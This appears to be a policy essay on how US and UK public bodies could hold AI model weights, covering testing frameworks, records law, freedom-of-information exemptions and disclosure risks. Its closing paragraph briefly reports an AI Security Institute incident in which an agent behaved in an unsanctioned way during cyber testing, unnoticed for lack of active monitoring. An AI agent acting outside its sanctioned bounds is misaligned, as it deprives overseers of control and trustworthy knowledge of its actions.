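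One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads it. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and the president's science adviser. Under section 3, the Commerce Department has only a consultative role, acting through the standards agency that houses CAISI.

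The other is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order makes that access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It also provides that section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

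Access before that first release can last at most thirty days. The order doesn't mention weights or say what an agency must return or delete when the period ends. The requirements on "use" could include such a rule, but any rule would be in the framework, which the White House has shown only to selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting on 4 August to review the draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

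Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some details of the draft from people briefed on it. The draft covers only closed models. During the review, the government would limit which employees could access a model, log their access in detail and store the models "in high-security environments". That could equally mean government machines or secure machines that the developer controls. If it means government machines, American agencies would briefly have custody of the files that are hardest to keep. Even then, it is unclear which agency would be the custodian, because officials from various parts of the administration would take part instead of a single office.

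The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also says that funding for some of the order's new tasks is unclear because the order relies on existing budgets. Both points would also matter for longer custody.

### Why thirty days is no guide to thirty years

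When an institute tests a model before release, the developer does most of what a custodian would have to do. The developer's engineers wrote the software, have the model running on current chips, and can answer questions the same day. An institute acting as custodian would have to do this work itself once those engineers had moved on or the company had closed. A good record of testing new models is therefore weak evidence that an institute could restart an old one after two changes of hardware.

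The risk of theft also grows with time. Suppose, for illustration, that a facility has a 1% chance each year of losing a file to an intruder. The chance of losing it is about 0.08% over 30 days and about 26% over 30 years, even if attackers never improve. Access logs and a short list of approved staff may be adequate for 30 days but quite inadequate for 30 years.

Developers also have less to gain from long custody. They submit new models partly because testers find weaknesses that developers can fix before release. Retired models don't offer that benefit, and the company may see a deposit mainly as a risk that its secrets will leak. The institutes are also too new to have shown that they can keep anything for long. AISI was founded after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

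The testing record shows only that the institutes employ people who can judge whether a model behaves as its documents describe, and who are used to working with models without safeguards. An archive has few such people and would need them to check a deposit on arrival and again whenever it moved the model to new machines. It would be sensible for an archive to hold the file and an institute to carry out those checks, though the developer would then have to trust two public bodies.

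### Government collections of proprietary software

Evidence about long custody has to come from collections that have kept companies' software for many years. The closest example is the National Software Reference Library, which belongs to NIST, the standards agency that also houses CAISI. According to NIST's *Library Contents*, the library collects the original media of off-the-shelf software and computes a hash for each file.

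The library exists mainly for criminal investigators. A seized computer may hold an enormous number of files, most of which came with ordinary programs. Investigators compare the hashes of those files with the library's list and set the known ones aside. Matches can also help them decide where to look, as in NIST's example of a fraud case in which the list reveals several versions of bookkeeping software on one machine.

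The agency publishes the list but not the software. According to NIST's *Overview*, it first released the list in October 2001 and updated it quarterly, and by December 2006 the list held over 38 million file signatures. The Library of Congress (2012) explained that the list includes each product's name, version and manufacturer, and each file's name, size and hash. Researchers who need the software itself can work on an isolated network inside the library, with copies of the original media, individual files or "snapshots" of installed programs.

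A weights custodian could copy much of this, publishing a catalogue of hashes and letting researchers run models only on machines with no outside connection. But the comparison has limits, because a thief who broke into the library would mostly get programs that were once on public sale. The library can also do its main job without running any software, since a hash is just as useful when the program no longer starts.

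Stanford University's Cabrinety collection, a large addition to the library, shows that storage media can decay. It contains some 25,000 software and video game titles from the early decades of home computing, many of them on cassettes, floppy discs and game cartridges that were slowly deteriorating. According to NIST, the agency and Stanford spent several years making bit-for-bit copies of the original code and photographing the packaging. They placed the results in both Stanford's digital repository and the reference library. *The Cabrinety-NIST Project*, a paper on the management of the work, covers how the two institutions divided responsibilities.

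The copying saved the data but did not settle who could use it. NIST (2013) announced that Stanford would make all the code available once it had addressed the intellectual property issues. Stanford owned the discs and cartridges, but other people still held rights in the programs on them. Those programs were decades old, and most no longer had commercial value. A custodian of AI weights could expect more resistance, and would do better to get permission for research use at the time of deposit, while the rights holder is still there to give it.

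Copyright deposit at the Library of Congress would miss nearly all model weights. US law requires publishers to send the Library two copies of works they publish in the country, with many exemptions. Publishing generally means distributing copies to the public, so a developer that sells a closed model's answers and keeps its weights secret has probably never legally published them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a human author.

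Companies that register copyright in a program also send a deposit, normally the first and last 25 pages of source code, and may black out parts that contain trade secrets. These pages are enough to identify the program but far too little to run it, so the Copyright Office has received deposits for many commercial programs without acquiring working copies. An equivalent rule for AI might leave an archive with only a small portion of each model's weights.

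Compulsory deposit has also faced a successful constitutional challenge. Valancourt Books, a small Virginia publisher that prints its books on demand, refused to send the Copyright Office free copies of its titles and sued when the office threatened fines. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the demand took the company's property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. A statute that ordered a developer to hand over its weights without compensation would face the same objection, and far more money would be at stake than in Valancourt's case, which involved a few hundred paperbacks.

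## Whether deposited weights become government records

Once a public body holds a developer's weights, their status under records law determines who may destroy them, who must keep them and whether they can be returned to the developer. A US agency can't destroy a government record or give it away except through procedures that NARA oversees, but it can delete most other files it owns without asking anyone. Two agencies could therefore hold identical copies of a model, and only one would need permission to delete its copy. A separate legal test determines whether the public can demand a copy.

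### The definition and NARA's memorandum

The Federal Records Act applies to recorded information in any form that a federal agency made or received under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved the information, or have good reason to preserve it, as evidence of what the government did or because the data are informative. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*, excludes library and museum material kept solely for reference or exhibition, and duplicates kept only for convenience.

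Read literally, this could cover almost any model an agency stored, since weights are recorded information that took a great deal of knowledge to produce. NARA has resisted such broad readings. When it revised its regulations in 2009, a commenter argued that virtually all documentary materials are records. NARA clarified some sections but kept a category of nonrecord material, as *Federal Records Management Revision* (2009) explains.

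On 21 August 2026, NARA applied the definition to AI in a memorandum, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The memorandum is mainly about agency staff using chatbots and doesn't mention weights. NARA tells agencies to consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into their systems or controlled it, and whether they need to keep it for business or legal reasons. The memorandum doesn't explain how to weigh these factors against each other.

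NARA is more definite about software. It considers an AI program a record if the agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or modifies a commercial product so much that "the coding is unique". Models "written by or for the agency" are therefore likely to be records, while commercial applications such as Gemini and ChatGPT likely are not. NARA had already given the same three conditions for ordinary software in *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.1, General Technology Management Records* (2024).

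This line suits a word processor better than a closed frontier model. Millions of people have the word processor, so little is lost when an agency deletes its copy. The developer of a closed model sells access to it and keeps the weights, so they aren't off-the-shelf software in that sense. If an agency did obtain the weights, it might one day have the only copy left. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that NARA considered this situation.

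Each agency decides whether its own material is a record, but the Archivist of the United States, who heads NARA, can make a determination that binds every agency. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), an agency that can't reach a clear answer should treat the material as a record.

### Four ways an agency might come to hold a model

A commercial model that a federal archive keeps sealed is probably not a record. The archive received the file and is preserving it, but nobody in government made it, changed it or used it to decide anything. The exclusion for library and museum material also fits a file that the archive keeps only for future reference. If the developer has only lent the file, the archive may not have "received" it in the legal sense. The regulations leave the status of loaned material open and advise agencies to ask a lawyer. If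 the model is not a record, no official schedule would set a date for destroying it, and the archive would have to rely on its agreement with the developer.

The status of a commercial model that CAISI tested and then kept is harder to determine. The test reports would almost certainly be records. The weights would be unmodified commercial software, which NARA says is likely not a record. But CAISI would have used the model in official work and relied on the results, and it might need the weights again if the developer disputed the results.

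The terms of the handover could settle whether the weights are a record. NARA gives the example of data that an agency bought on condition that it return them to the vendor after training an AI system. Such data are likely not a record, and a model lent for testing on similar terms is much the same. Without such terms, CAISI might well be unable to decide, and would then have to treat the weights as a record.

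CAISI would then have a problem if it had also promised the developer to delete the weights. The U.S. Code forbids agencies to destroy federal records or transfer them out of government ownership except under the statute's procedures. The simplest solution would be to classify the weights as a "transitory" record, which is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for meeting legal or financial obligations. Agencies can destroy these records when they no longer need them. A model that the government held for 30 days under Executive Order 14409 could qualify, but one that CAISI kept for years to compare with newer models could not.

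It is similarly unclear whether the copy of o3 at Los Alamos is a government record. The laboratory has installed the model on its own supercomputer and uses it for research, so several of NARA's general factors favour treating the copy as a record. The rule on commercial software weighs against this if the weights are unchanged since OpenAI delivered them.

An agency might instead pay a contractor to retrain a commercial model on its case files. The retrained version is probably a record, because the contractor made it for the agency and no other customer has it. NARA's phrase about unique coding fits this case badly, since retraining changes the weights and can leave the program code untouched, but the memorandum also lists models. If the agency only gave a commercial model standing instructions, the instructions could be a record, but the weights would probably not become one because they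 would still be a commercial product.

Engineers often adapt a model by training a much smaller file, called an adapter, which adjusts the model's calculations as it runs and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter could be a record even if the original weights are not, but it is useless without them. Agencies must keep their records usable until it is time to destroy or transfer them, and NARA noted in its 2024 guidance that this often means keeping the software too. An agency with an adapter would therefore have good reason to keep the original commercial weights as well.

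A model that an agency commissions is the clearest case of a record. Under US federal regulations, data created for the government's use are federal records once the contractor delivers them or the government has legal control of them. The contract must also require enough technical documentation for people to understand and use the data, which an archive would be unlikely to get from a commercial developer.

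### What the label means for deletion

A record can still be destroyed within a few years if its schedule allows it. NARA publishes general schedules for types of record that most agencies have. Its memorandum directs agencies to item 012 of *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019) for AI software they develop themselves.

Item 012 covers programs that an agency developed solely to use or maintain a database that an approved schedule already allows it to destroy. The agency may delete the program once it has deleted the database. A model built to search old benefit claims would therefore be due for deletion along with the claims, although the agency could keep it longer if it still had a business use. A model that works with permanent records needs its own schedule.

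The rules are less clear for a general-purpose model that an agency uses for translation, drafting and programming. Item 012 may not cover such a model, despite NARA's advice, because the model does not exist solely to serve one database. If no other schedule covers it, the model would be an unscheduled record. Agencies must treat unscheduled records as permanent until NARA approves a schedule, according to eCFR, so the agency could not lawfully delete the model before then.

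The same gap currently protects some training data. NARA says its general schedules do not cover data that agencies manage separately solely to train AI, though it is considering adding them. If those data are records and the agency has no schedule of its own for them, it must keep them indefinitely, even though it might be free to delete the model it trained on them.

Schedule 3.1 lets agencies destroy source code five years after the system closes, even when the system's records are permanent. The duty to keep records usable should stop an agency from deleting the code while it still has the weights, but an archive receiving the weights would be wise to ask specifically for the code.

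An agency can't keep a model past its scheduled destruction date just because historians might want it. eCFR's *Implementing Disposition* (2009) makes approved schedules mandatory. To keep records longer, an agency generally needs NARA's written permission, unless it needs them for less than a year, has asked NARA to change the schedule or is under a court order to keep them. The general schedules also allow longer retention for business use, but an agency would struggle to show that keeping a model for future historians counts as business use.

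A university or foundation could ask for a model that an agency was about to destroy. The agency would need NARA's approval to donate it, the recipient would have to agree not to sell it as a record, and the donation could not cost the government anything. If NARA found the donation contrary to the public interest, the agency would have to destroy the model.

NARA can also stop agencies from destroying a whole type of record by withdrawing its approval in a letter or bulletin. It could use this power to protect every retired model that counts as a federal record, but not nonrecord models. Under the regulations, agencies should purge nonrecord material when they no longer need it for reference, and they don't need NARA's approval to do so. Most of the models an archive would want are unmodified commercial ones, which are also the ones agencies can most easily delete without anyone outside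 noticing.

Making every model a record would not fix this, since most records eventually reach a destruction date. A model gets lasting protection when NARA decides it is permanently valuable, and the memorandum gives no criteria for deciding this about AI.

Permanent status would not prevent the government from destroying a dangerous model. Under a provision dating from 1943, the Archivist and the head of the agency holding a record can jointly decide that it is a continuing menace to health, life or property. The Archivist must then eliminate the menace immediately, by any method he considers necessary. Congress was presumably thinking of physical hazards such as flammable film. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might also qualify, although it is debatable whether an encrypted file in a vault is a "continuing menace". The provision partly answers Häggström's objection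 to promises of unconditional preservation.

Courts can also order destruction, for example if a model contains unlawfully collected personal data. An agency must notify NARA when the order covers permanent or unscheduled records, and NARA will raise any concerns if the records have significant historical value.

### Gifts, loans and custody at a distance

A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the weights to NARA as historical material under section 2111 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. NARA could accept them only if it judged the gift to be in the public interest, and the limit on what it can accept from private sources would still rule out many commercial models.

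Section 2111 expressly allows restrictions on how people may use the papers of presidents and other officials, but its clause on information from private sources has no such wording. NARA might still agree that nobody may run a donated model, though that agreement would have less support in the statute than a former president's restrictions on access to his letters.

If the developer lends the weights instead, it can ask for them back. Keeping title also gives the developer a claim against the government for keeping or using the model without the developer's consent. How much that claim is worth depends partly on the precedent set by the dispute over Richard Nixon's papers.

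After resigning in 1974, Nixon agreed to deposit his presidential papers with the General Services Administration, which then ran the National Archives. He kept title to them and the right to stop others from viewing or using them, except in response to valid legal process, as the court recounted in *Richard Nixon v. United States*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977)*, the agreement would also have let him destroy his White House tapes within ten years or upon his death.

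Congress overrode the agreement before the end of the year. It ordered the government to keep the tapes and papers regardless of any agreement made under section 2111, and gave every executive agency access to them for lawful government use. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the government had taken Nixon's property and owed him compensation. If a developer lent its weights to an archive, Congress could likewise pass a law to take them, but the developer could demand payment.

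NARA can also take legal custody of material that another institution stores. *Custody Without Possession* (Potter, 2026) describes NARA's arrangement with the University of North Texas, which dates from 2006. The university stores websites and publications of defunct federal bodies and gives the public access to them, while NARA has legal custody. The Government Publishing Office has a similar arrangement for some of its online publications.

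According to Potter, NARA has considered leaving large collections in agencies' cloud storage and taking control of them there, partly because data is difficult to move. Roughly 300 terabytes from the 2010 census reached NARA on a truck. Potter found no working system for taking control of permanent records in agencies' clouds, and NARA's ordinary transfer procedure still moves both the files and legal custody.

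Model weights are easy to move by comparison, so the reason to leave them in place would be to keep thieves from intercepting them in transit. NARA could have legal custody of a model that stayed at a national laboratory with better-protected computers. Leaving the only copy with the developer would be riskier, because the weights would be lost if the company wiped the drive. Potter's examples are government material, so NARA would need legal authority to accept a private company's model.

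### The position in the UK

Ownership matters more in the UK. The *Public Records Act 1958* covers information recorded "by any other means whatsoever", which is broad enough to include weights. According to The National Archives, public records include administrative and departmental records that belong to the Crown, in particular the records of a government department or records held in one.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a model that it commissioned and owned would probably be a public record. So would a modified version if the contract gave the government ownership. A commercial model on loan to AISI would still belong to its developer, so it probably would not be a public record, however much AISI used it. A sealed model on loan to the archive probably would not be one either, for the same reason.

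If ministers turned AISI into a separate corporation at arm's length from government, the Act might not cover even its own records. The National Archives says the Act covers such bodies only if their founding law or a later order includes them.

The department chooses which public records to preserve permanently, under the archive's guidance. It must destroy the rest or, with any necessary approval, dispose of them in another way, such as presenting them to another institution. The deadline for transferring selected records is 20 years, but The National Archives says it can take digital records earlier because they are vulnerable when technology changes.

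Even after transfer, the Keeper of Public Records, who heads the archive, can authorise the destruction of a public record if it duplicates another or there is "some other special reason" not to keep it. The Keeper needs the approval of the Secretary of State and of any other minister primarily concerned with that class of record. As in the US, the archive could therefore legally destroy a model that proves too dangerous to keep.

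If the UK archive accepted a commercial model as a gift or loan, the Keeper would probably have a duty to look after it. The *Public Records Act 1958* requires the Keeper to take all practicable steps to preserve "records under his charge", a phrase that does not exclude private material. A model on loan to the archive would therefore have some statutory protection against neglect, whereas the protection of a model on loan to AISI would depend mainly on the terms of the loan.

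The Act also lets ministers appoint other institutions as places of deposit for public records selected for permanent preservation. This could allow a secure computing centre to store a government-owned model, but the centre would need suitable facilities for public inspection, which few operators of secure sites want to offer. The department that transferred the model could also ask for its temporary return. The National Archives normally meets such requests by providing access on site or digitally, but the Act entitles the department to the return of the record itself.

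## Freedom-of-information requests for weights and related papers

A public body that must keep a file under records law may also have to release it under freedom-of-information law. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for a copy of its records without giving a reason. Requesters may publish what they receive, so releasing weights to one of them would in effect release the weights to everyone.

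Suppose CAISI tests a closed model in 2027 and keeps the weights after the developer retires it. In 2031, a rival company requests a copy. Such a request is realistic, since *FOIA Exemption 4* (Turner and Castellano, 2017) describes government contractors using the law both to protect their own information and to obtain their competitors' submissions. The file's size would be a weak reason to refuse. According to ACUS's *Freedom of Information Act*, agencies must supply records in the format the requester chooses if they can readily do so, and copying an 800-gigabyte file to a hard drive is easy.

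### Whether the weights are an agency record

*Procedural Requirements*, part of the Department of Justice's official guide to FOIA, begins with the rule that the law applies only to agencies. CAISI and NARA are in the executive branch and have to answer requests, but the Library of Congress does not because it is part of the legislature. Henry Kissinger gave the Library transcripts of his official telephone calls in 1976, while he was Secretary of State. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused to make the State Department retrieve them for people who had requested them under FOIA.

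The rival company must also show that the weights are an "agency record". The Supreme Court set the test in a 1989 case in which the publisher Tax Analysts sought the court decisions the Justice Department received in tax cases. According to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, the agency must have created or obtained the material and control it when the request arrives.

CAISI clearly obtained the weights, so the dispute would be about whether it controls them. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, considers four factors: whether the supplier meant to keep control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the material as it likes, how far staff relied on the material, and whether they made it part of the agency's files. A strict loan agreement would help CAISI on the first two, but CAISI's use of the model in official tests would help the requester on the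 other two.

The closest precedent concerns CLERVER, video-conferencing software created by Sandia National Laboratories. John Gilmore asked the Energy Department for the program and its source code, intending to put them on the internet. The company that ran Sandia owned the copyright, and the department had only a licence to use the program for government purposes. Judge William Orrick (1998) held in *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* that the department did not control CLERVER because its rights were so restricted. He followed a ruling about a legal database at the Justice Department that distinguished possessing a publisher's licensed material from controlling it.

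Orrick added that CLERVER would not be an agency record even if the department owned it, because the program revealed nothing about how the department worked or made decisions. This second ground is less secure because, as he acknowledged, courts had derived it from the law's legislative history and not from its text. The reasoning also applies less well to a tested model than to conferencing software. Orrick distinguished two cases in which judges had treated software as a record. People needed one program to understand and manipulate the data in a government health study, and the Commerce Department used the other to decide how to perform audits.

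A requester could compare CAISI's weights to the program in the health study. If CAISI reported that a model could plan a cyberattack, outsiders could not repeat the test without the model. CAISI could answer that its prompts, scores and transcripts already show how it reached its conclusion. CAISI's argument is probably the better one, but *Gilmore* is one trial court's decision, and other judges need not follow it. In another dispute, *Case No. VFA-0254, 26 DOE ¶ 80,149*, Energy Department officials could not tell from the evidence whether the software was a record, and sent the case back for more investigation.

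Whether FOIA applies could depend on the form of the deposit. A sealed deposit on loan would give an archive very little control. NARA also treats donated historical material as outside FOIA and opens it on the donor's terms. But if a developer gave CAISI title to a copy with no restrictions on its use, CAISI could hardly deny that it controlled the file. Giving up title is also the best protection against losing the copy in a bankruptcy, so developers have to weigh that protection against greater exposure to FOIA requests.

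The law would still cover the file if an agency paid a company to store it, because it includes records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos is different because a contractor runs the laboratory and uses the model for research. Orrick held that Sandia's operator was not a government agency, even though it worked in a government-owned laboratory. A request for o3 would probably fail unless the Energy Department owned or controlled the copy.

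### The exemptions CAISI could use

If a court decided that the weights were an agency record, CAISI could still withhold them under one of FOIA's nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified for national security, and judges seldom overrule the government on it. An agency can classify information even after someone has requested it, provided senior officials are involved. Exemption 1 would be the obvious choice for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for an ordinary retired chatbot.

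Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. If the NSA held the weights, it could cite a 1959 law that protects information about its activities. CAISI has no equivalent law. The White House has recently relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Model weights do not look much like either. Congress has also been renewing that law for short periods, so it is an uncertain basis for keeping weights secret over the long term.

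Exemption 4 is the most natural fit. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4* divides it into trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. The appeals court in Washington defines trade secrets narrowly, so a developer would be safer relying on confidentiality. In *Gilmore*, Orrick concluded that Exemption 4 would have protected CLERVER anyway. The test at the time included whether release would cause substantial competitive harm, and he found that free distribution would reduce the copyright's value to zero. According to the Department of Justice, no court had expressly recognised that kind of harm for copyrighted software before.

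The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It left open whether that promise is always necessary. Developers of closed models already keep their weights private, and a deposit agreement could include the government's promise.

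A model's falling commercial value matters less after *Argus Leader*, though a rule Congress added in 2016 may still make it relevant. The rule lets agencies withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Judges have enforced this rule. In one case described in FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, a judge rejected the Commerce Department's claims to protect internal discussions because the department had not shown that it had considered the harm.

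Judges disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. Some have required genuine damage to the supplier's business, while a federal judge in California held that losing confidentiality is itself the harm. Under the first view, CAISI would have to explain in 2031 what the developer still stood to lose. It could argue that old weights reveal design choices the company uses in its current models. Agencies also cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority.

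CAISI would have to release any part of the record that it could reasonably separate from the exempt part. It is unclear how this would apply to the weights themselves, since a random tenth of the numbers would be useless to an honest researcher, and courts don't require agencies to produce meaningless fragments. CAISI could release the file's name, date, size and hash, but a developer might object even to the size, which roughly indicates how many weights the model has.

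Under a 1987 executive order, agencies normally notify a company when someone requests its confidential commercial information, and give it time to object before any release. If CAISI rejected the developer's objections, it would have to explain why and allow time before releasing the file. The developer could then sue to block the release, in a reverse-FOIA suit. A bankrupt developer might not be around to object or sue. CAISI could still refuse the request on its own initiative, but it might have to find out who had bought the rights to the model before it could show that anyone was keeping it private.

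### The same request in Britain

The rival company might ask for AISI's copy instead. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The British test is whether the department "holds" the information, regardless of who owns it. A model on loan to AISI could therefore fall under the Act even though it is probably not a public record.

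The Act does not cover information that an authority holds only on behalf of someone else. An archive storing a sealed deposit for a developer could rely on this exclusion. AISI would have more difficulty doing so, because it would have used the model for its own testing.

DSIT's strongest exemption would be for information received in confidence, which it may withhold if somebody could successfully sue for breach of confidence over the release. This exemption is "absolute", meaning DSIT doesn't have to apply the Act's separate public-interest test, although judges consider the public interest when they decide whether a breach of confidence is justified.

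DSIT could also argue that the weights were a trade secret, that release would damage somebody's commercial interests, or that national security required secrecy. It may refuse on these grounds only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. DSIT should easily meet this test for a recent frontier model, because release would let anyone retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, while the public could learn most of what it needs to know about AISI from the test reports. A minister can also certify that national security requires the exemption, though the requester can challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

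British law gives the developer fewer procedural rights than American law does. An official code of practice encourages departments to consult companies, but the Act doesn't entitle companies to notice or an appeal. A developer that found out about a planned release in time could ask a court to prevent a breach of confidence. A disappointed requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

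All these rights depend on which body holds the file. The Act does not cover GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, or the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Parliament also excluded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder, when it created the agency in 2022. Ministers could end the public's right to request a model by moving it to one of these bodies, without changing freedom-of-information law.

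The two countries' rules differ for models that anyone can download. DSIT could refuse to copy them because the requester can reasonably get them elsewhere. In the US, the Justice Department withheld court decisions that were already public, and the Supreme Court held that their availability did not excuse the department, according to vLex's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*. CAISI might therefore have to supply its copy of a Chinese open-weight model to someone who could have downloaded it.

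### When the exemptions expire

Some of these exemptions expire within the time that archives plan for. The periods below apply to the main grounds for refusing to release weights or related papers.

| Ground for refusal | When it lapses |
|---|---|
| US: classified information (Exemption 1) | Classification of permanently valuable records normally ends after 25 years; officials can extend it for some subjects to 50 or 75 years |
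| US: confidential commercial information (Exemption 4) | No fixed date |
| US: internal deliberations (part of Exemption 5) | 25 years |
| UK: trade secrets and commercial interests (section 43) | 30 years |
| UK: formulation of government policy (section 35) | 20 years |
| UK: prevention of crime and other law enforcement (section 31) | 100 years |
| UK: information received in confidence (section 41) | No fixed date |
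| UK: national security (section 24); health and safety (section 38) | No fixed date |

Britain counts its 20- and 30-year periods from the start of the year after a record's creation, so the commercial exemption for a weights file created in 2026 would lapse at the end of 2056. If officials keep records from different years together as one file, the Act treats them all as dating from the latest. An archive that added an inspection report to the deposit each year might keep postponing the date, perhaps unintentionally.

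After 2056, DSIT could still refuse to release a dangerous model on national security or health and safety grounds, or to prevent crime, but it would need to show that the danger was real at the time of the request. A model that was alarming in 2026 may be harmless in 2057. The developer may also have disappeared, with nobody likely to sue for breach of confidence. The law would then probably favour release, which would help historians and do little harm.

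In the US, the greater danger is that the weights will stop meeting Exemption 4's conditions, rather than that the exemption will expire. The buyer of a bankrupt developer might publish the weights, or nobody might be left to keep them private. The government could then withhold a dangerous model's weights only by classifying them, which it can do only for information that it owns, produces or controls. Weights that the government does not control are probably not agency records either, so FOIA may seldom cover weights that cannot be classified. But such a case is conceivable, because courts decide what counts as control under FOIA, while officials decide it for classification.

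### What the public could get instead

The papers about a deposit are easier to obtain than the weights. The custodian creates many of these papers, so it can't claim those belong to the developer. It can also redact secret passages without making the rest useless.

The deposit agreement would show what the custodian had promised. CAISI would be a party to it and would clearly have a record of it, although the developer could ask to withhold prices or technical details. In Britain, a tribunal ruled in 2006 that terms Derry City Council had negotiated with the airline Ryanair were not information the council had "obtained" from Ryanair, so the exemption for confidences did not cover the contract as a whole. DSIT would have to rely on other exemptions to withhold a negotiated deposit agreement.

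Access logs would be the most useful papers for checking whether the custodian had kept its promises. If the agreement permitted only storage, an entry showing that someone had run the model would be evidence of a breach. Officials could redact staff names and details that would help a thief find the machine. The date and general purpose of each session would often be safe to release, though an intelligence agency would probably try to withhold those too.

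The outcome of a request for test reports is harder to predict. The government can withhold drafts, internal advice and instructions for reproducing a dangerous result. It would be reasonable to request a final report with the protected passages removed, especially now that CAISI publishes less. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports days after the June 2026 executive order, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026).

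A developer might also deposit its pre-retirement interview with a model. Exemption 4 may not apply, because a model's remarks about its own retirement are not obviously commercial, and a company that had published part of the interview would have difficulty claiming that part was confidential. The personal privacy exemptions protect human beings, so they would not cover the model's privacy. The developer's best argument would be that the interview, like the weights, remained under the developer's control.

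### How real requests have ended

The biggest recent test concerns the White House's framework for reviewing models before release. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), it also asked them to release separable passages and list anything they withheld. The group sued on 1 September and specified in its *Complaint* (2026) that it wanted the unclassified terms and procedures, not the classified tests.

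By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) carries the subtitle "Very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

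On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld as classified, protected by another statute and part of internal deliberations. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. The government also treated these messages as confidential commercial information, saying the names came from the companies' customer lists.

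According to the complaint, an unnamed White House official reportedly described the framework as unclassified in August. By October the government was arguing that releasing it could gravely damage national security. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in early November, so a judge may yet reject some of them. The government might use the same arguments to withhold a deposit agreement, including the names of the developers that signed it. The request did establish that the framework existed as a written document, along with its length and the date officials gave it, which is more than the White House had volunteered.

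In an earlier American request, made in March 2025, the Christian legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF, 2025) asked NIST for messages between CAISI's staff and members of its consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". It is unclear what NIST released, if anything.

Freedom-of-information requests in Britain have had mixed results. In March 2025 New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Someone soon asked DSIT for the chatbot records of four other ministers. In its *Response* (2025), the department confirmed that it had the information but refused to release it. DSIT's *FOI2025-00262* (2025) records the refusal that May of a more general request for ministers' interactions with chatbots.

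Valliance's request about the British government's agreement with OpenAI was more productive. Valliance asked which problems the partnership would address and how many projects had gone beyond experiments. IT Brief UK reported that, according to Valliance, the reply indicated no trials had taken place. Requesters can thus sometimes find out what a government has done under an AI agreement without seeing the technology. Published requests for AISI's own testing agreements are hard to find, so it is uncertain how DSIT would handle one.

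### The risks of disclosure and of secrecy

A requester could get dangerous weights from CAISI only if a court found that CAISI controlled the file and every exemption failed. The developer would probably also have a chance to sue to block the release. A release could not be undone, but weights are less likely to get out this way than through theft. Releasing logs and agreements also carries some risk, since they could help a thief work out where a model is and who can reach it. Careful redaction would remove most of that risk.

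Too much secrecy is the more likely problem. Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that Congress can't oversee programmes whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify. The same would be true if an archive let another agency use a sealed model. In both countries, officials can sometimes refuse to say whether they hold something, so an outsider might not know there was anything to challenge.

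Freedom-of-information law also covers only recorded information. If a custodian keeps no log of who ran a model, a requester can't make it produce one. AISI's account of an incident during its cyber testing on 28 July 2026 illustrates the problem. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI itself chose to make the incident public and planned to introduce active monitoring of future tests. It said such monitoring would have revealed the agent's behaviour.

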